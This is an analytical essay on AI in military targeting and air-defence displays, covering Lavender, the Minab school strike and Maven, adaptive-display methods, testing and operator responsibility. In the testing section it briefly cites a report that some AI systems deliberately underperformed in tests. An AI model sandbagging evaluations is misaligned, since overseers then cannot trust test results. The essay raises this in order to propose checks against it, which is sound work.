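Less official information is available about the Israeli systems, and accounts differ on what one of them is. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent around 20 seconds on a name before approving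 a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, and that nobody required them to look at the underlying intelligence.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. This conflicts less with the officers' account than it appears to, because people can use a database with scores as a list, and the requirement to examine each target doesn't establish how long analysts spent doing so. However, the officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the military has seen the screens.

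If the officers are right about the check, it could have caught few of the program's errors. They said the army had reviewed a sample of several hundred names and found the program right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 names would be wrong. Even if half of those were women, which is a generous assumption, checking for a male voice or name would remove 50 and leave 50 wrong among 950. If nearly all the wrongly marked people were men, it would remove almost none. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. A large intelligence service could find 6,000 hours over a few months, but not in the first weeks of a war.

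Abraham's sources also described how software estimated the number of civilians in a house. If half the residents of a neighbourhood had left, the software counted a home that normally held ten people as holding five. But families tend to leave together, so many houses would have held ten people or none. The average also ignored the fact that a man who still comes home at night is more likely than most to have a family there, even though, according to the same report, another program alerted the officers when a marked man came home. An operator who saw "5" would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

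The Gospel proposes buildings as targets, rather than people. The Israeli military described it on its website in 2023 as a system that extracts intelligence automatically and gives a human researcher a recommendation, with the aim of a complete match between the recommendation and the researcher's conclusion. A weakness of this aim is that the match can improve because the researcher stops disagreeing, without the program getting any better. The Navy's threat-rating program had a similar weakness, because its designers tested it against officers' opinions instead of what the aircraft were.

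In February 2025, the Associated Press reported, citing an Israeli intelligence officer who had worked with the targeting systems, that a person's profile listed intercepted calls with their times and the other callers' names and numbers. Analysts had to take an extra step to hear the recording or read a translated transcript. The officer also described profiles whose only incriminating item was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which turned out to be a list of at least 1,000 school pupils taking exams. To see the mistake, an analyst would have had to open the file and be able to read Arabic. The Israeli military said that AI makes its intelligence work more accurate and that analysts and senior officers check the targets.

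### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

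The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) had reported that officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* had given the same explanation, citing two sources. The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error on the target list.

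Later reports by CNN (7 July) and Bloomberg (September) cover what people could have known, and both rely on unnamed officials. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises the CNN report. The table combines both reports with the satellite images and the school's website.

| Information about the site | Where it was | Did it reach those who approved the strike? |
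| --- | --- | --- |
| It was a Revolutionary Guard facility (out of date) | The main intelligence database, and then Maven | Yes |
| Iranian target records were years old and needed review | Warnings in the target databases | Yes, according to CNN's sources, who say commanders bypassed them |
| The site had changed | An analyst's note in a separate tool, which Bloomberg dates to 2019 | No |
| It had a fence, its own entrance and playground markings | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | No account says that they looked |
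| A school stood beside the compound | The school's own website | No account says that they looked |

The fault in the data is well established. The record was wrong, and the note that could have corrected it was in a tool not connected to the main database. Even a perfect display of the record would have shown a Revolutionary Guard facility. This kind of mistake also happens without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners got another building's location wrong and checked that location against databases that still had the embassy at its old address.

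It is less clear whether the display was also at fault. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and commanders set them aside to save time. If so, the display worked. Bloomberg's sources say that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. This suggests that they saw no such flag there and took its absence as reassurance. An operator can learn something from a missing warning, as from a missing IFF reply, only if the equipment would normally have produced one.

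Both accounts could be true. The warnings may have stayed in the source databases when the records moved into Maven, or the commanders and their staff may have been looking at different screens. Nobody has published enough to decide between these two explanations.

Palantir told Bloomberg that other people are responsible for the data in Maven and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that the check some staff had expected was previously missing or weaker. The new functions might have flagged the playground at Minab if they compared the target's record with recent images, but not if they checked only the main database, where the record was consistent.

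Bloomberg's sources attribute two other effects to the software. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours of staff time to several minutes. That work included assessing how each target fitted the aims of the operation, so it gave people an occasion, if not a duty, to look at the sites. Maven was also used between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews, and its recommended targets for the first day included the site. A reviewer who received the site at that point may well have assumed that a person or program had already checked it.

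On this evidence, AI did not create the false record. It probably helped the record pass through quickly, and some people relied on it for a check it did not perform. The administration's order for an overwhelming first assault would have shortened the review whatever software was used. Cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm also removed a possible check. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a specialist would have questioned it.

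### A warning on too many records

If CNN's sources are right, commanders bypassed the warnings, but poor warnings may also be to blame. Aydogan reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so the same warning could have appeared on a large share of the target list.

In an invented example, ten of 1,000 targets are no longer military, and 500 records, including those ten, carry an "out of date" warning. The warning has a likelihood ratio of about 2, and 2 per cent of the flagged targets are no longer military. A hurried commander who ignores every warning will be right about 98 of every 100 flagged targets, and people learn to ignore warnings from results like these. A more specific warning, such as "new fence and entrance since last review", would appear on far fewer records and be much harder to dismiss.

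Even the weak warning could have helped analysts decide what to check again. At ten minutes each, checking 500 records would take 83 hours, or a little over eight hours for ten analysts. Real checks may well take longer, but this was a planned attack on buildings, which would not move in the meantime.

According to Aydogan, the analysts updated records of mobile and more threatening sites first and those of fixed sites last. That order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move, and for protecting American forces. It is less suited to protecting civilians, because a fixed building's use can change, and a missile aimed from an old record will still hit it. Ranking records by the harm an error would do, as well as by threat, would have moved sites close to other buildings up the list.

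### How often the systems are wrong

O'Connor reports that American forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the war's first month. If 1 per cent were misidentified, that would be 130 targets. If Minab was the only error, the rate would be below 0.01 per cent. Public information is consistent with either rate, because journalists and investigators learn mostly of errors that kill many people in places they can get information from. No published figure shows how often targeting staff made such mistakes before Maven, so outsiders can't tell whether the software has raised or lowered the rate. Even if it lowered the rate, it could have increased the number of mistakes by allowing so many more strikes.

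The Pentagon has not made public most of what it knows about the Minab strike. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered the usual final stage of a damage assessment, a review by analysts of all the relevant images and intelligence. His sources also say that Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October, Pentagon officials intended to hold the investigation's report until after the November elections at the earliest.

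Outside bodies have therefore judged the results of the strikes more than what operators saw on their screens. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes a UN fact-finding mission that found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike. Neither finding depends on whether Maven displayed a warning, but a designer trying to prevent similar strikes would need to know whether it did.

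### What CSET recommends

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in April 2025, ten months before Minab, offers the most practical advice on using such systems. It is mainly about commanders who plan whole operations, so it covers the individual operator's screen in less detail.

CSET's first recommendation is that commanders set criteria, based on context and risk, for when and where their units may use an AI system, and prepare to change its settings as conditions change. This fits the argument that no fixed list suits every scenario. For a planned strike on fixed sites, a criterion might be that no target goes forward on a record more than a year old unless an analyst has looked at a recent image. In a fight against mobile launchers, even an hour might be too long. But commanders would be writing rules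 for themselves. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders at the start of the war bypassed a warning for speed, and they could have waived their own criterion just as easily. CSET partly anticipates this, warning that organisations may rely too much on these tools in extreme situations, when they are willing to accept more risk.

CSET also wants operators to learn what a system can and can't do, with formal examinations for those who take part in lethal operations. After Minab, an obvious exam question is whether the software checks the age of the records it displays. Some staff thought it did, though Bloomberg's sources don't know why. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Training could correct that fairly easily, but it would help less when an operator already knows the limits and has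 only 20 seconds to decide.

The other recommendations are regular certification of units that use AI, an officer in each unit responsible for its safe use, and a record of system flaws and users' mistakes. Certification would be especially useful when a supplier replaces the language model or adds a new check, because operators may keep trusting the software as if it still worked like the old version. The record of mistakes would have to include near misses. According to Bloomberg's source, Palantir's new functions have already caught some anomalies in target intelligence. For each one, someone could find out what the operator's screen had shown before the software flagged the anomaly.

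## Ways to let the display change with the scenario

CSET advises adjusting an AI system's settings as conditions change, but that leaves open who should choose what appears on the screen, and when. Officers can choose months in advance, a program can choose during the engagement, or the two can share the choice. This section compares six methods, using a hypothetical aircraft as the example.

A ship is patrolling near a busy airway. An aircraft in the airway is flying level at 30,000 feet and 450 knots and sending a civil IFF code. At 45 nautical miles from the ship, it leaves the airway and heads almost straight for the ship. A minute later, at about 37 miles, it starts to descend at 2,500 feet a minute. It will be overhead in five minutes.

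The aircraft may be an airliner diverting to an airport 60 miles beyond the ship. Airliners usually need about three miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so one at 30,000 feet would start down at least 90 miles from the runway, and this aircraft has about 97 to go. But it may be an attacker. An intelligence report warned last week that attackers elsewhere in the region had copied civil codes.

Every display shows the aircraft's position, course and speed, and has room for a few more items. The table shows what each method might add.

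| Method | In the airway | After the turn | During the descent | Important items still hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package prepared for a busy airway | Civil code, airway, flight plan, altitude | The same items; the airway line now reads "outside" | The same items; the altitude figure falls | Airport ahead, report of copied codes |
| Fixed core plus items for an airliner | Civil code and altitude trend (core), airway and flight plan | The same items; the airway line now reads "outside" | The same items; the trend reads "descending" | Radar emissions, report of copied codes |
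| Items triggered by exceptions | Civil code | Adds "left airway" and closest point of approach | Adds "descending" and the airport ahead | Report of copied codes |
| Items chosen by computed value | Nothing more | Radar emissions | Radar emissions | Airport ahead |
| Items learned from operators | Civil code, airway | Adds altitude | Adds flight plan | Airport ahead, state of the IFF receiver |
| Summary by an AI agent | "Airliner on its route" | "Airliner has left its route, reason unknown" | "Airliner probably diverting to the airport ahead" | Report of copied codes, results of searches the agent did not run |

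### Packages that officers prepare before the mission

The doctrine packages on Aegis ships control how the combat system behaves. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification, describes a function with which people enter doctrine by hand, to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions to threats. A navy could prepare display settings in the same way:

1. Before deployment, a board of officers lists the scenarios it expects, such as a busy airway in peacetime or a missile attack at night.
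2. For each scenario, the board chooses the items to show, their order and the thresholds for alerts.
3. The crew practises with each package in a simulator.
4. The captain activates one package, and its name stays visible on every screen.
5. The captain switches packages when conditions that the board wrote down in advance occur.

The officers make their choices without time pressure, and the screen changes only when the captain orders it. But a package applies to every track, even though usually only one aircraft has stopped behaving as expected. If the captain activates the "attack expected" package because of the descending aircraft, the flight plans of 99 others may disappear too. Letting the operator apply a package to a single track would solve this.

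Somebody also has to notice that the scenario has changed. The captain of *Vincennes* was busy with gunboats, and a captain in that position may not think to change the display. Feldman and colleagues add that designers cannot foresee every context, such as an exercise between allies that can look like war or a cold war that can look like peace. They conclude that the system itself has to adapt and be open about how it does so.

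### A fixed core with items for the suspected type

Here designers and officers choose a small core of items once, and the display always shows them. The core might contain the aircraft's altitude and its trend, and the latest IFF reply and its age. During the engagement, a program or the operator selects the likely type of aircraft, and the display adds the items from that type's template.

One objection is that a changing screen is harder to learn. In *Dynamic versus static menus* (1989), Mitchell and Shneiderman had 63 people complete tasks with menus that either kept a fixed order or moved the most used items to the top. In the first set of tasks, people using the changing menus were significantly slower. The difference disappeared in the second set, but 81 per cent still preferred the fixed order.

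*Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces* (Hallenberg and Palmgren, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology written with Saab, reports that radar operators had similar trouble with several changes at once. Four experienced operators looked at prototypes in which an AI system would rearrange windows on a radar display. They could follow a change in one window, but changes in two at once confused them, and when three changed they could follow none.

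Designers can avoid much of this by giving every item a permanent place. The flight plan, for example, would always appear in the same corner, and that corner would stay blank when the plan isn't needed. This wastes some of the screen, but an operator can learn where to look. The program should also make one change at a time and mark it. When the operators in the thesis saw a list of targets reorder itself, they asked for arrows and numbers showing how far each target had moved, and wanted the target they were examining to stay selected.

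A more serious objection is that when the program guesses wrong, it hides the evidence against its guess. If it labels the aircraft an airliner, it shows the flight plan and withholds the radar emissions, which might have shown that the aircraft was a fighter. The operator then has little reason to question the label.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an example from outside air defence, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A repair tag covered the light that would have shown the operators that a valve was wrongly closed. A second valve had stuck open, and its indicator failed. In a control room with about 2,000 alarms, the operators took eight minutes to find the first fault and two hours and 20 minutes to find the second. More data would have helped them only if it had included the positions of those two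 valves.

To guard against this, the display can reserve one place for the strongest evidence against the current label. This place would show "attackers have copied civil codes in this region" while the label is "airliner", and "airport ahead on this course" if the label changes to "attacker". The program can find such evidence only if it keeps comparing the aircraft with other types, so designers should have it always consider at least an airliner, a friendly military aircraft and an attacker.

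The display should also indicate what it has left out and let the operator open the full data with one press. As with the warnings on Iranian target records, a specific notice, such as "two hidden items contradict 'airliner'", would be more useful than a generic "nine items hidden" beside nearly every aircraft.

### Items that appear when something unexpected happens

An exception-triggered display shows very little until an aircraft does something unexpected. Designers set the normal values before the mission, and the program adds items when a reading falls outside them. This is close to how surveillance operators describe their job. All the operators Hallenberg and Palmgren interviewed said in some way that their purpose was to find anomalies and their causes, which requires knowing what is normal. An earlier thesis, *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*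 (Bung Tidblom and Jansson, 2021), developed ideas for radar aircraft crews, and an abnormality detector and a timeline were among the most promising.

The method works well for our aircraft. The display shows the closest point of approach when the aircraft turns and the airport ahead when it descends, just when the operator needs an explanation.

A sudden turn on the screen may also be an error in which the software has attached one aircraft's track to another. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, points out that sparse or late evidence makes it uncertain which reading belongs to which object. The alert should therefore show whether the same IFF code arrived before and after the turn. Farrell also wants the system to convey ambiguity and ignorance to the operator. In this case, "possibly a different aircraft" would be more accurate than "airliner,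 turning".

Designers have to decide how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alert. If each of 100 aircraft crosses an alert threshold once an hour, the crew gets about 12 alerts in seven minutes. A storm that pushes 20 airliners out of the airway could add 20 more almost at once. Higher thresholds would produce fewer alerts, but they would also delay the alert for an aircraft turning slowly toward the ship.

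An attacker who stays in the airway at a normal height triggers no exception. A crew that is used to seeing only exceptions may come to treat a quiet screen as proof of safety, much as some Central Command staff apparently did when Maven showed no warning. A few items that don't depend on the aircraft's behaviour, such as the report of copied codes, should stay visible throughout.

The label also affects what counts as an exception. The crew of the *Vincennes* believed that an F-14 was attacking. If the expected profile for such an attack had been a descent, the airliner's steady climb would have been an exception, and an alert reading "climbing, descent expected" could have appeared while the coordinator was calling out a false descent. If the designers had included climbing in the profile, no alert would have appeared.

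### A program that computes which item is most useful

The program can instead calculate, at every radar update, which item would most reduce the expected loss, and select it. Before the engagement, engineers and intelligence staff supply the probabilities, and senior officers specify how bad each of the two errors would be.

This method has a weakness that is easy to miss. Suppose 1 per cent of aircraft in the area are hostile, the two errors are equally costly, and the turn and descent have likelihood ratios of 5 and 3. The probability that our aircraft is hostile then rises from 1 to 5 per cent after the turn and to 13 per cent during the descent. (This assumes that the two cues are independent, which is doubtful, since a diverting airliner often does both.)

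Detecting a fighter's radar, with a likelihood ratio of 50, would raise the initial probability from 1 per cent to only 34 per cent, which doesn't justify firing. After the turn, it would raise the probability from 5 per cent to 72 per cent. The program therefore sensibly starts to show radar emissions at the turn.

The airport ahead, however, never gets a value above zero. Suppose that 80 per cent of airliners that turn and descend like this have an airport ahead of them, compared with 10 per cent of attackers. Learning that there is an airport would reduce the probability that the aircraft is an attacker from 13 per cent to 2, and learning that there is none would raise it to 41. Both are below 50 per cent, so the program would advise holding fire either way, and it leaves the item out.

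But the operator may not share the program's estimate of 13 per cent. An operator who has just read about copied codes and sees an aircraft descending toward the ship may put the probability at 60 per cent and be ready to fire. Learning about the airport would lower this operator's estimate to 16 per cent and prevent the shot. The program hides the airport from an operator who needs to see it, because it calculates the value of showing it from its own estimate.

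The operator could enter a suspicion, such as "possible attacker", with a single key, and the program could then choose items that might change the decision of someone with that suspicion. A simpler remedy is to reserve a place for contrary evidence here too, whatever its computed value.

### Selection learned from operators

Developers can record which items operators open in each situation and train a model to predict the next one, instead of asking experts for probabilities. Past operators' choices then indirectly determine what the display shows during an engagement. In our aircraft example, the model would bring up the altitude after the turn because most past operators asked for it at that point, which would save the current operator a few seconds.

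Like a model trained on officers' threat ratings, this model learns the operators' habits, and the display can then reinforce them. If the display hides the state of the IFF receiver, operators open it less often, and the model ranks it even lower after the next round of training. Developers could avoid this by recording choices only in simulator sessions where the full list is on the screen.

A learned filter may also fail in new conditions. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Greg Search (2026) describes a related problem with AI agents that fly uncrewed aircraft. Search, a US Air Force test pilot, supervised the first live flight of such an agent on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area, which is easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot, but it made an inappropriate turn and he had to step in. He argues that people should judge a task by how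 hard it is for the agent. An agent trained to support ground troops over a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a different mission over a rectangle than to the same mission over another shape.

His proposals would suit filters too. Before a mission, the crew would compare the data they expect, including sensor quality, with the training data. Simulator runs would map where the agent is reliable. A filter trained in the Persian Gulf might be reliable near airways but poor among fishing boats and drones. When a situation has few counterparts in the training data, the filter should alert the crew and return to the fixed core.

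This check would miss an attacker who flies like an airliner, because the data would look familiar and the program would not return to the core.

### AI agents that search, choose and summarise

An AI agent can do more than pick from a list. Developers decide which databases and sensors it may use, and during the engagement it decides what to look up, what to keep and how to word the result. After our aircraft turns, the agent might check the flight plan, look for storms and nearby airports, and write one sentence for the operator.

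Airbus says it has defined around 90 specialised agents for military use. One is a "data selector" that identifies relevant images, sensor data and text. Another can send drones or satellites to collect more data. Airbus says its framework is meant to prevent invented statements and make results traceable. These are the company's claims about a system in development, and Airbus gives no error rates.

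Collecting new data is an advantage because the other five methods can only rearrange the data the ship already has. But in this case the operator has five minutes, so a drone would help only if it were already close by.

The operator also has to trust the summary. Language models often drop the limits on a statement when they shorten a text. Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). In a direct comparison, the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. A similar error on a warship would be shortening "civil code, last received four minutes ago" to "civil code".

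The order of the inputs can also matter. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models answered questions best when the relevant document came first or last in a long input and worse when it was in the middle. Both studies used older models and ordinary text, so their error rates don't carry over to the models of 2026 or to sensor data. But the studies do show which errors a navy should look for before relying on a newer model.

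A true summary can also hide evidence. An operator who reads "Airliner probably diverting to the airport ahead" can't tell whether the agent never looked for reports of copied codes, found none, or found one and left it out. The agent should therefore list its searches beside the summary, including those that failed or returned nothing, and link each claim to a timestamped reading. Feldman and colleagues want a permanent record that connects inputs to recommendations, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. The fixed core should stay outside the agent's control so that the operator can compare the summary with readings the agent did not select.

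### A trial with radar operators

Hallenberg and Palmgren also tested how an adaptive filter affects performance as workload rises. Their six participants were all Saab employees. Five had military experience with such displays, and the sixth was a human-factors engineer who replaced an operator at the last minute.

Each round lasted a minute. The screen showed 150 aircraft and ships, and every ten seconds black rings appeared around five of them. Participants had to click these five, so the highest possible score was 30. In half of these rounds, a simulated filter enlarged three of the five and faded the other two along with everything else. To raise the workload, the experimenters played a series of letters in some rounds and asked participants to report when a letter matched the previous one (easier) or the one two places back (harder).

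| Extra task | Better with the filter | Better without it | Tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Match with the previous letter | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Match with the letter two places back | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Hallenberg and Palmgren tested too few people to establish their conclusion that the filter helps under high workload. Even if the filter made no difference, at least four of the five people whose results differed between the displays would do better with it about 19 per cent of the time. The results also show which display each person did better with, but not by how much. The ratings of control changed more clearly with workload. With no extra task, all six participants felt at least as much in control without the filter as with it, while under the highest workload the ratings favoured the filter.

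Participants missed almost none of the enlarged targets, and none once they had an extra task. But they found the faded ringed targets harder to spot than ringed targets on the ordinary display, and a total score can hide this. Suppose (the trial doesn't give these numbers) that someone finds 20 of the 30 targets without the filter, including eight of the 12 it would fade. With the filter, they find all 18 enlarged targets but only four of the faded ones. Their score rises from 20 to 22, but they miss eight faded targets instead of four, and if one of those is an attacker, the filter has made the ship less safe.

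The experimenters wanted to study the visual design by itself, so they assumed that the filter's priorities were correct, and every enlarged target was one the participants were meant to click. The trial supports fading over complete removal, since people could still find some of the faded targets when they had time. It didn't test what happens when the filter enlarges the wrong aircraft, and nobody in it had to decide whether an aircraft was hostile.

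### How to test a filter

A useful test needs contacts whose true identity the experimenters know, and operators who don't know it. The navy could proceed as follows:

1. Prepare several scenarios that differ in the share of hostile aircraft, the traffic, the enemy's tactics and the condition of the sensors. Keep some of them secret from the filter's designers.
2. In each scenario, include pairs of aircraft that look alike at first, such as an airliner diverting to an airport and an attacker with a copied civil code.
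3. Have comparable crews handle the same aircraft with the filter, with the best fixed list, and with their present display.
4. Remove one cue at a time, and see whether the display reports that it is missing.
5. Corrupt one cue at a time, for example by attaching an IFF reply to the wrong track or freezing the altitude.
6. Force the filter to assume the wrong scenario, and measure how long the crew takes to notice.
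7. Count attacks on harmless aircraft and missed attackers separately in every scenario, because an average could conceal a disaster in one of them.

Operators' opinions can't replace these counts. When the letter task in the Chalmers trial got harder, three participants rated their own performance 20, 20 and 70 per cent lower, although their scores did not fall. Satisfaction still matters, because people may switch off a filter they dislike, but it doesn't show whether they identify aircraft correctly.

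The full procedure would take one crew almost 17 hours for one display. Removing each of 12 cues once and corrupting each once gives 24 faulty versions, plus the intact one. Testing all 25 in four scenarios, once with a harmless aircraft and once with a hostile one, takes 200 runs of five minutes each. The experimenters could first run the software without people to find the faults that change what it shows, and then test crews on the worst of those.

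Testing one fault at a time also misses failures that occur only when two faults combine. Twelve cues form 66 pairs, and each pair can fail in four ways if each cue can be either missing or wrong. CNAS argues that in complex systems nobody can map every such interaction in advance, so the crew will still need the core and the full data after the filter has passed its tests.

The filter can also run at sea without showing its output to the crew. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how crews test Aegis doctrine with firing disabled, and quotes an officer with decades of Aegis experience whose rule is to "build a little, test a little". The filter would record what it would have shown for each passing aircraft, and staff could later check the aircraft's identity. A few months near an airway would provide data on thousands of airliners and a good estimate of how often the filter presents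 a harmless aircraft as dangerous. Few attackers or none would appear in that time, so staff would still need simulation to estimate how often the filter presents a dangerous aircraft as harmless.

An AI agent needs extra tests because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Experimenters should run each contact several times and shuffle the order of the inputs. CNAS (2026) reports that some AI systems have deliberately underperformed in tests, so it would be worth comparing test results with results from silent running at sea. The navy should repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes the model.

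Silent running doesn't remove all the risk either. Scharre notes that trading firms test their software on live market data with trading disabled. Yet in 2012 a new program at Knight Capital lost the firm $460 million in 45 minutes, and its developers had installed no switch to turn it off. A warship's crew should have a single key that returns every screen to the fixed core, and should practise working without the filter.

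## What the operator must be able to see to be responsible

Tests can show how often crews using a particular filter fire on the wrong aircraft, but they don't settle whether the operator is responsible for those mistakes. Armed forces usually hold the person who authorises fire responsible, even when software chose everything on their screen. Whether this is fair depends partly on what the display let the person understand and check.

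### Symbols without meaning

Hew argues that a badly designed command system can undermine a commander's moral agency, meaning the capacity to deserve praise or blame for an action. He starts from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives cards with Chinese symbols. He uses an English rulebook to choose which cards to send out. His answers look like a Chinese speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle was arguing against the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind.

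Hew puts a commander in the room. The cards become the symbols on a tactical display, and the output slot becomes the control panel. His argument then runs as follows:

1. A person who only matches symbols to responses by rule does not understand what the symbols are about.
2. Someone who acts without that understanding is not a moral agent in that action. Otherwise a thermostat would be one too.
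3. A command system can cause a commander to handle symbols in this way, by rote or out of habit.
4. Such a system therefore undermines the commander's moral agency.

Philosophers have mostly disputed the first premise. A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the room as a whole may understand Chinese. This reply is little help to a commander, because only a person can be court-martialed.

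The third premise seems weaker. Captain Rogers knew that the symbol on his screen stood for an aircraft that might kill his crew, and no real commander is as cut off from what the symbols mean as the man with the cards. Hew first suspected that the design of the whole combat centre on *Vincennes* had made the crew work mindlessly, but he decided that diagnosing this would mean solving the problem of other minds. He settled on the narrower claim that meaning gets lost when people and machines pass information to each other. His example is track 4474, the old number that someone on *Vincennes* may have looked up when Rogers asked about the approaching aircraft. This narrower claim is easier to believe and to design for. A display could answer such a query with "4474 now belongs to a distant aircraft; the inbound track is 4131".

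People can also follow a rule by rote and still be responsible for what they do. A crew that has drilled its response to an incoming missile may carry it out almost without thinking, and still answer for it, because its members understood the rule when they learned it. Hew compares his view with Aristotle's idea that an act is compulsory when its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it. Unlike the man in the room, who contributed nothing to his rulebook, the officers on an Aegis ship's doctrine board contributed a good deal to theirs. But they may have contributed nothing to a filter that a supplier trained.

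### Symbols nobody can check

Hew's other argument concerns a commander who understands the display perfectly well but can't tell whether it is true:

1. The symbols depict what a sensor's algorithm has inferred, and their truth depends on whether the equipment works and the crew is using it properly.
2. A person is not to blame for acting on a falsehood that he or she had no means of discovering.
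3. A commander with no way to check the equipment therefore lacks a necessary condition of moral agency when acting on the symbols.

The first premise rests on Hew's distinction between cameras, which extend human senses, and radar, which infers objects. An operator can see that a camera image is blurred, but a symbol for an aircraft looks equally crisp whether the inference behind it was strong or weak. Software can also make a camera infer objects. Hew's example is a digital camera with face detection, and the yellow boxes that Maven puts on drone images are a military equivalent. He also applies the condition to the commander's outputs, so someone who presses "engage" must be able to establish what will really happen.

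People often rely responsibly on instruments whose readings they can't check. An airline pilot landing in fog can't measure the aircraft's height by hand, and a doctor can't repeat a blood test at the bedside. Hew's condition allows for this. The commander must be able to confirm that the sensor is in working order and that the crew is using it in a way, and in weather, that earlier simulations or field trials have cleared, but doesn't have to verify every reading.

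This concession makes the condition reasonable and changes what the display has to show. The operator needs to know whether the equipment is working properly and whether present conditions resemble those of the trials, but doesn't need the raw radar returns. On *Vincennes*, the display would have had to show where the IFF panel's range gate was pointing. For an AI agent, it would have to show that the supplier had changed the model since the last trial. Hew leaves open how much testing is enough, and a commander who relies on trials is still trusting the people who ran them.

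The condition doesn't excuse carelessness. Hew follows Aristotle, who said a drunk man is responsible for his ignorance because he could have stayed sober. A commander who can check a sensor but chooses not to is still accountable. By that standard, the air-warfare adviser on *Vincennes*, who relayed a false report of descent without looking at his own console, has less of an excuse than an officer whose console never showed altitude.

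If a commander loses moral agency, responsibility might pass to the people who designed, built or authorised the system, but Hew knows of no established procedure for dividing it among them. He also stresses that his two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, so a navy can't certify that its operators are responsible by showing that they meet both.

### How much of the decision is the operator's

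In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to quantify a person's causal responsibility, which is how much the person affects the outcome. They separate this from the duties that an organisation assigns to the person. An operator may make the final decision on every launch and still rarely change the outcome.

When a machine classifies objects and a person decides whether to attack, their measure is

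> human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome for each object (attack or no attack), and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For an outcome with probability p,

> H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the attack that remains once we know the machine's classification. The human share is 0 if the classification determines every decision, and 1, or 100 per cent, if the decisions are unrelated to it.

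The main case is a weapon that detects and classifies objects, with a person who decides on each attack. One object in five is a target, and a mistake about a target counts one and a half times as much as a mistake about a harmless object. The person and the machine observe different properties of the object, such as how it looks and what signals it emits. They also differ in sensitivity, which is the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and for harmless objects. The model assumes that the person combines both sources perfectly.

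Suppose the machine has a sensitivity of 2 and the person has a sensitivity of 1. The paper's formulas then give the following results for 1,000 objects.

| Machine's classification | Person attacks | Person holds fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 178 | 15 |
| Not a target | 7 | 800 |

The person attacks 185 of the 1,000 objects, so H(Z) is about 0.69 bits. Once we know the machine's classification, about 0.135 bits remain, so the human share is just under 20 per cent. The person overrules the machine 22 times, which on balance spares about seven harmless objects and lets one more target escape, and this is the best the person could do.

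Douer and Meyer find that the person's share of responsibility stays below 20 per cent whenever the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. The share rises when the person weighs the two errors very differently from the designers. If the machine is three times as sensitive, a large enough disagreement raises the share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. The measure is the same whether the person must approve each attack or can only stop it.

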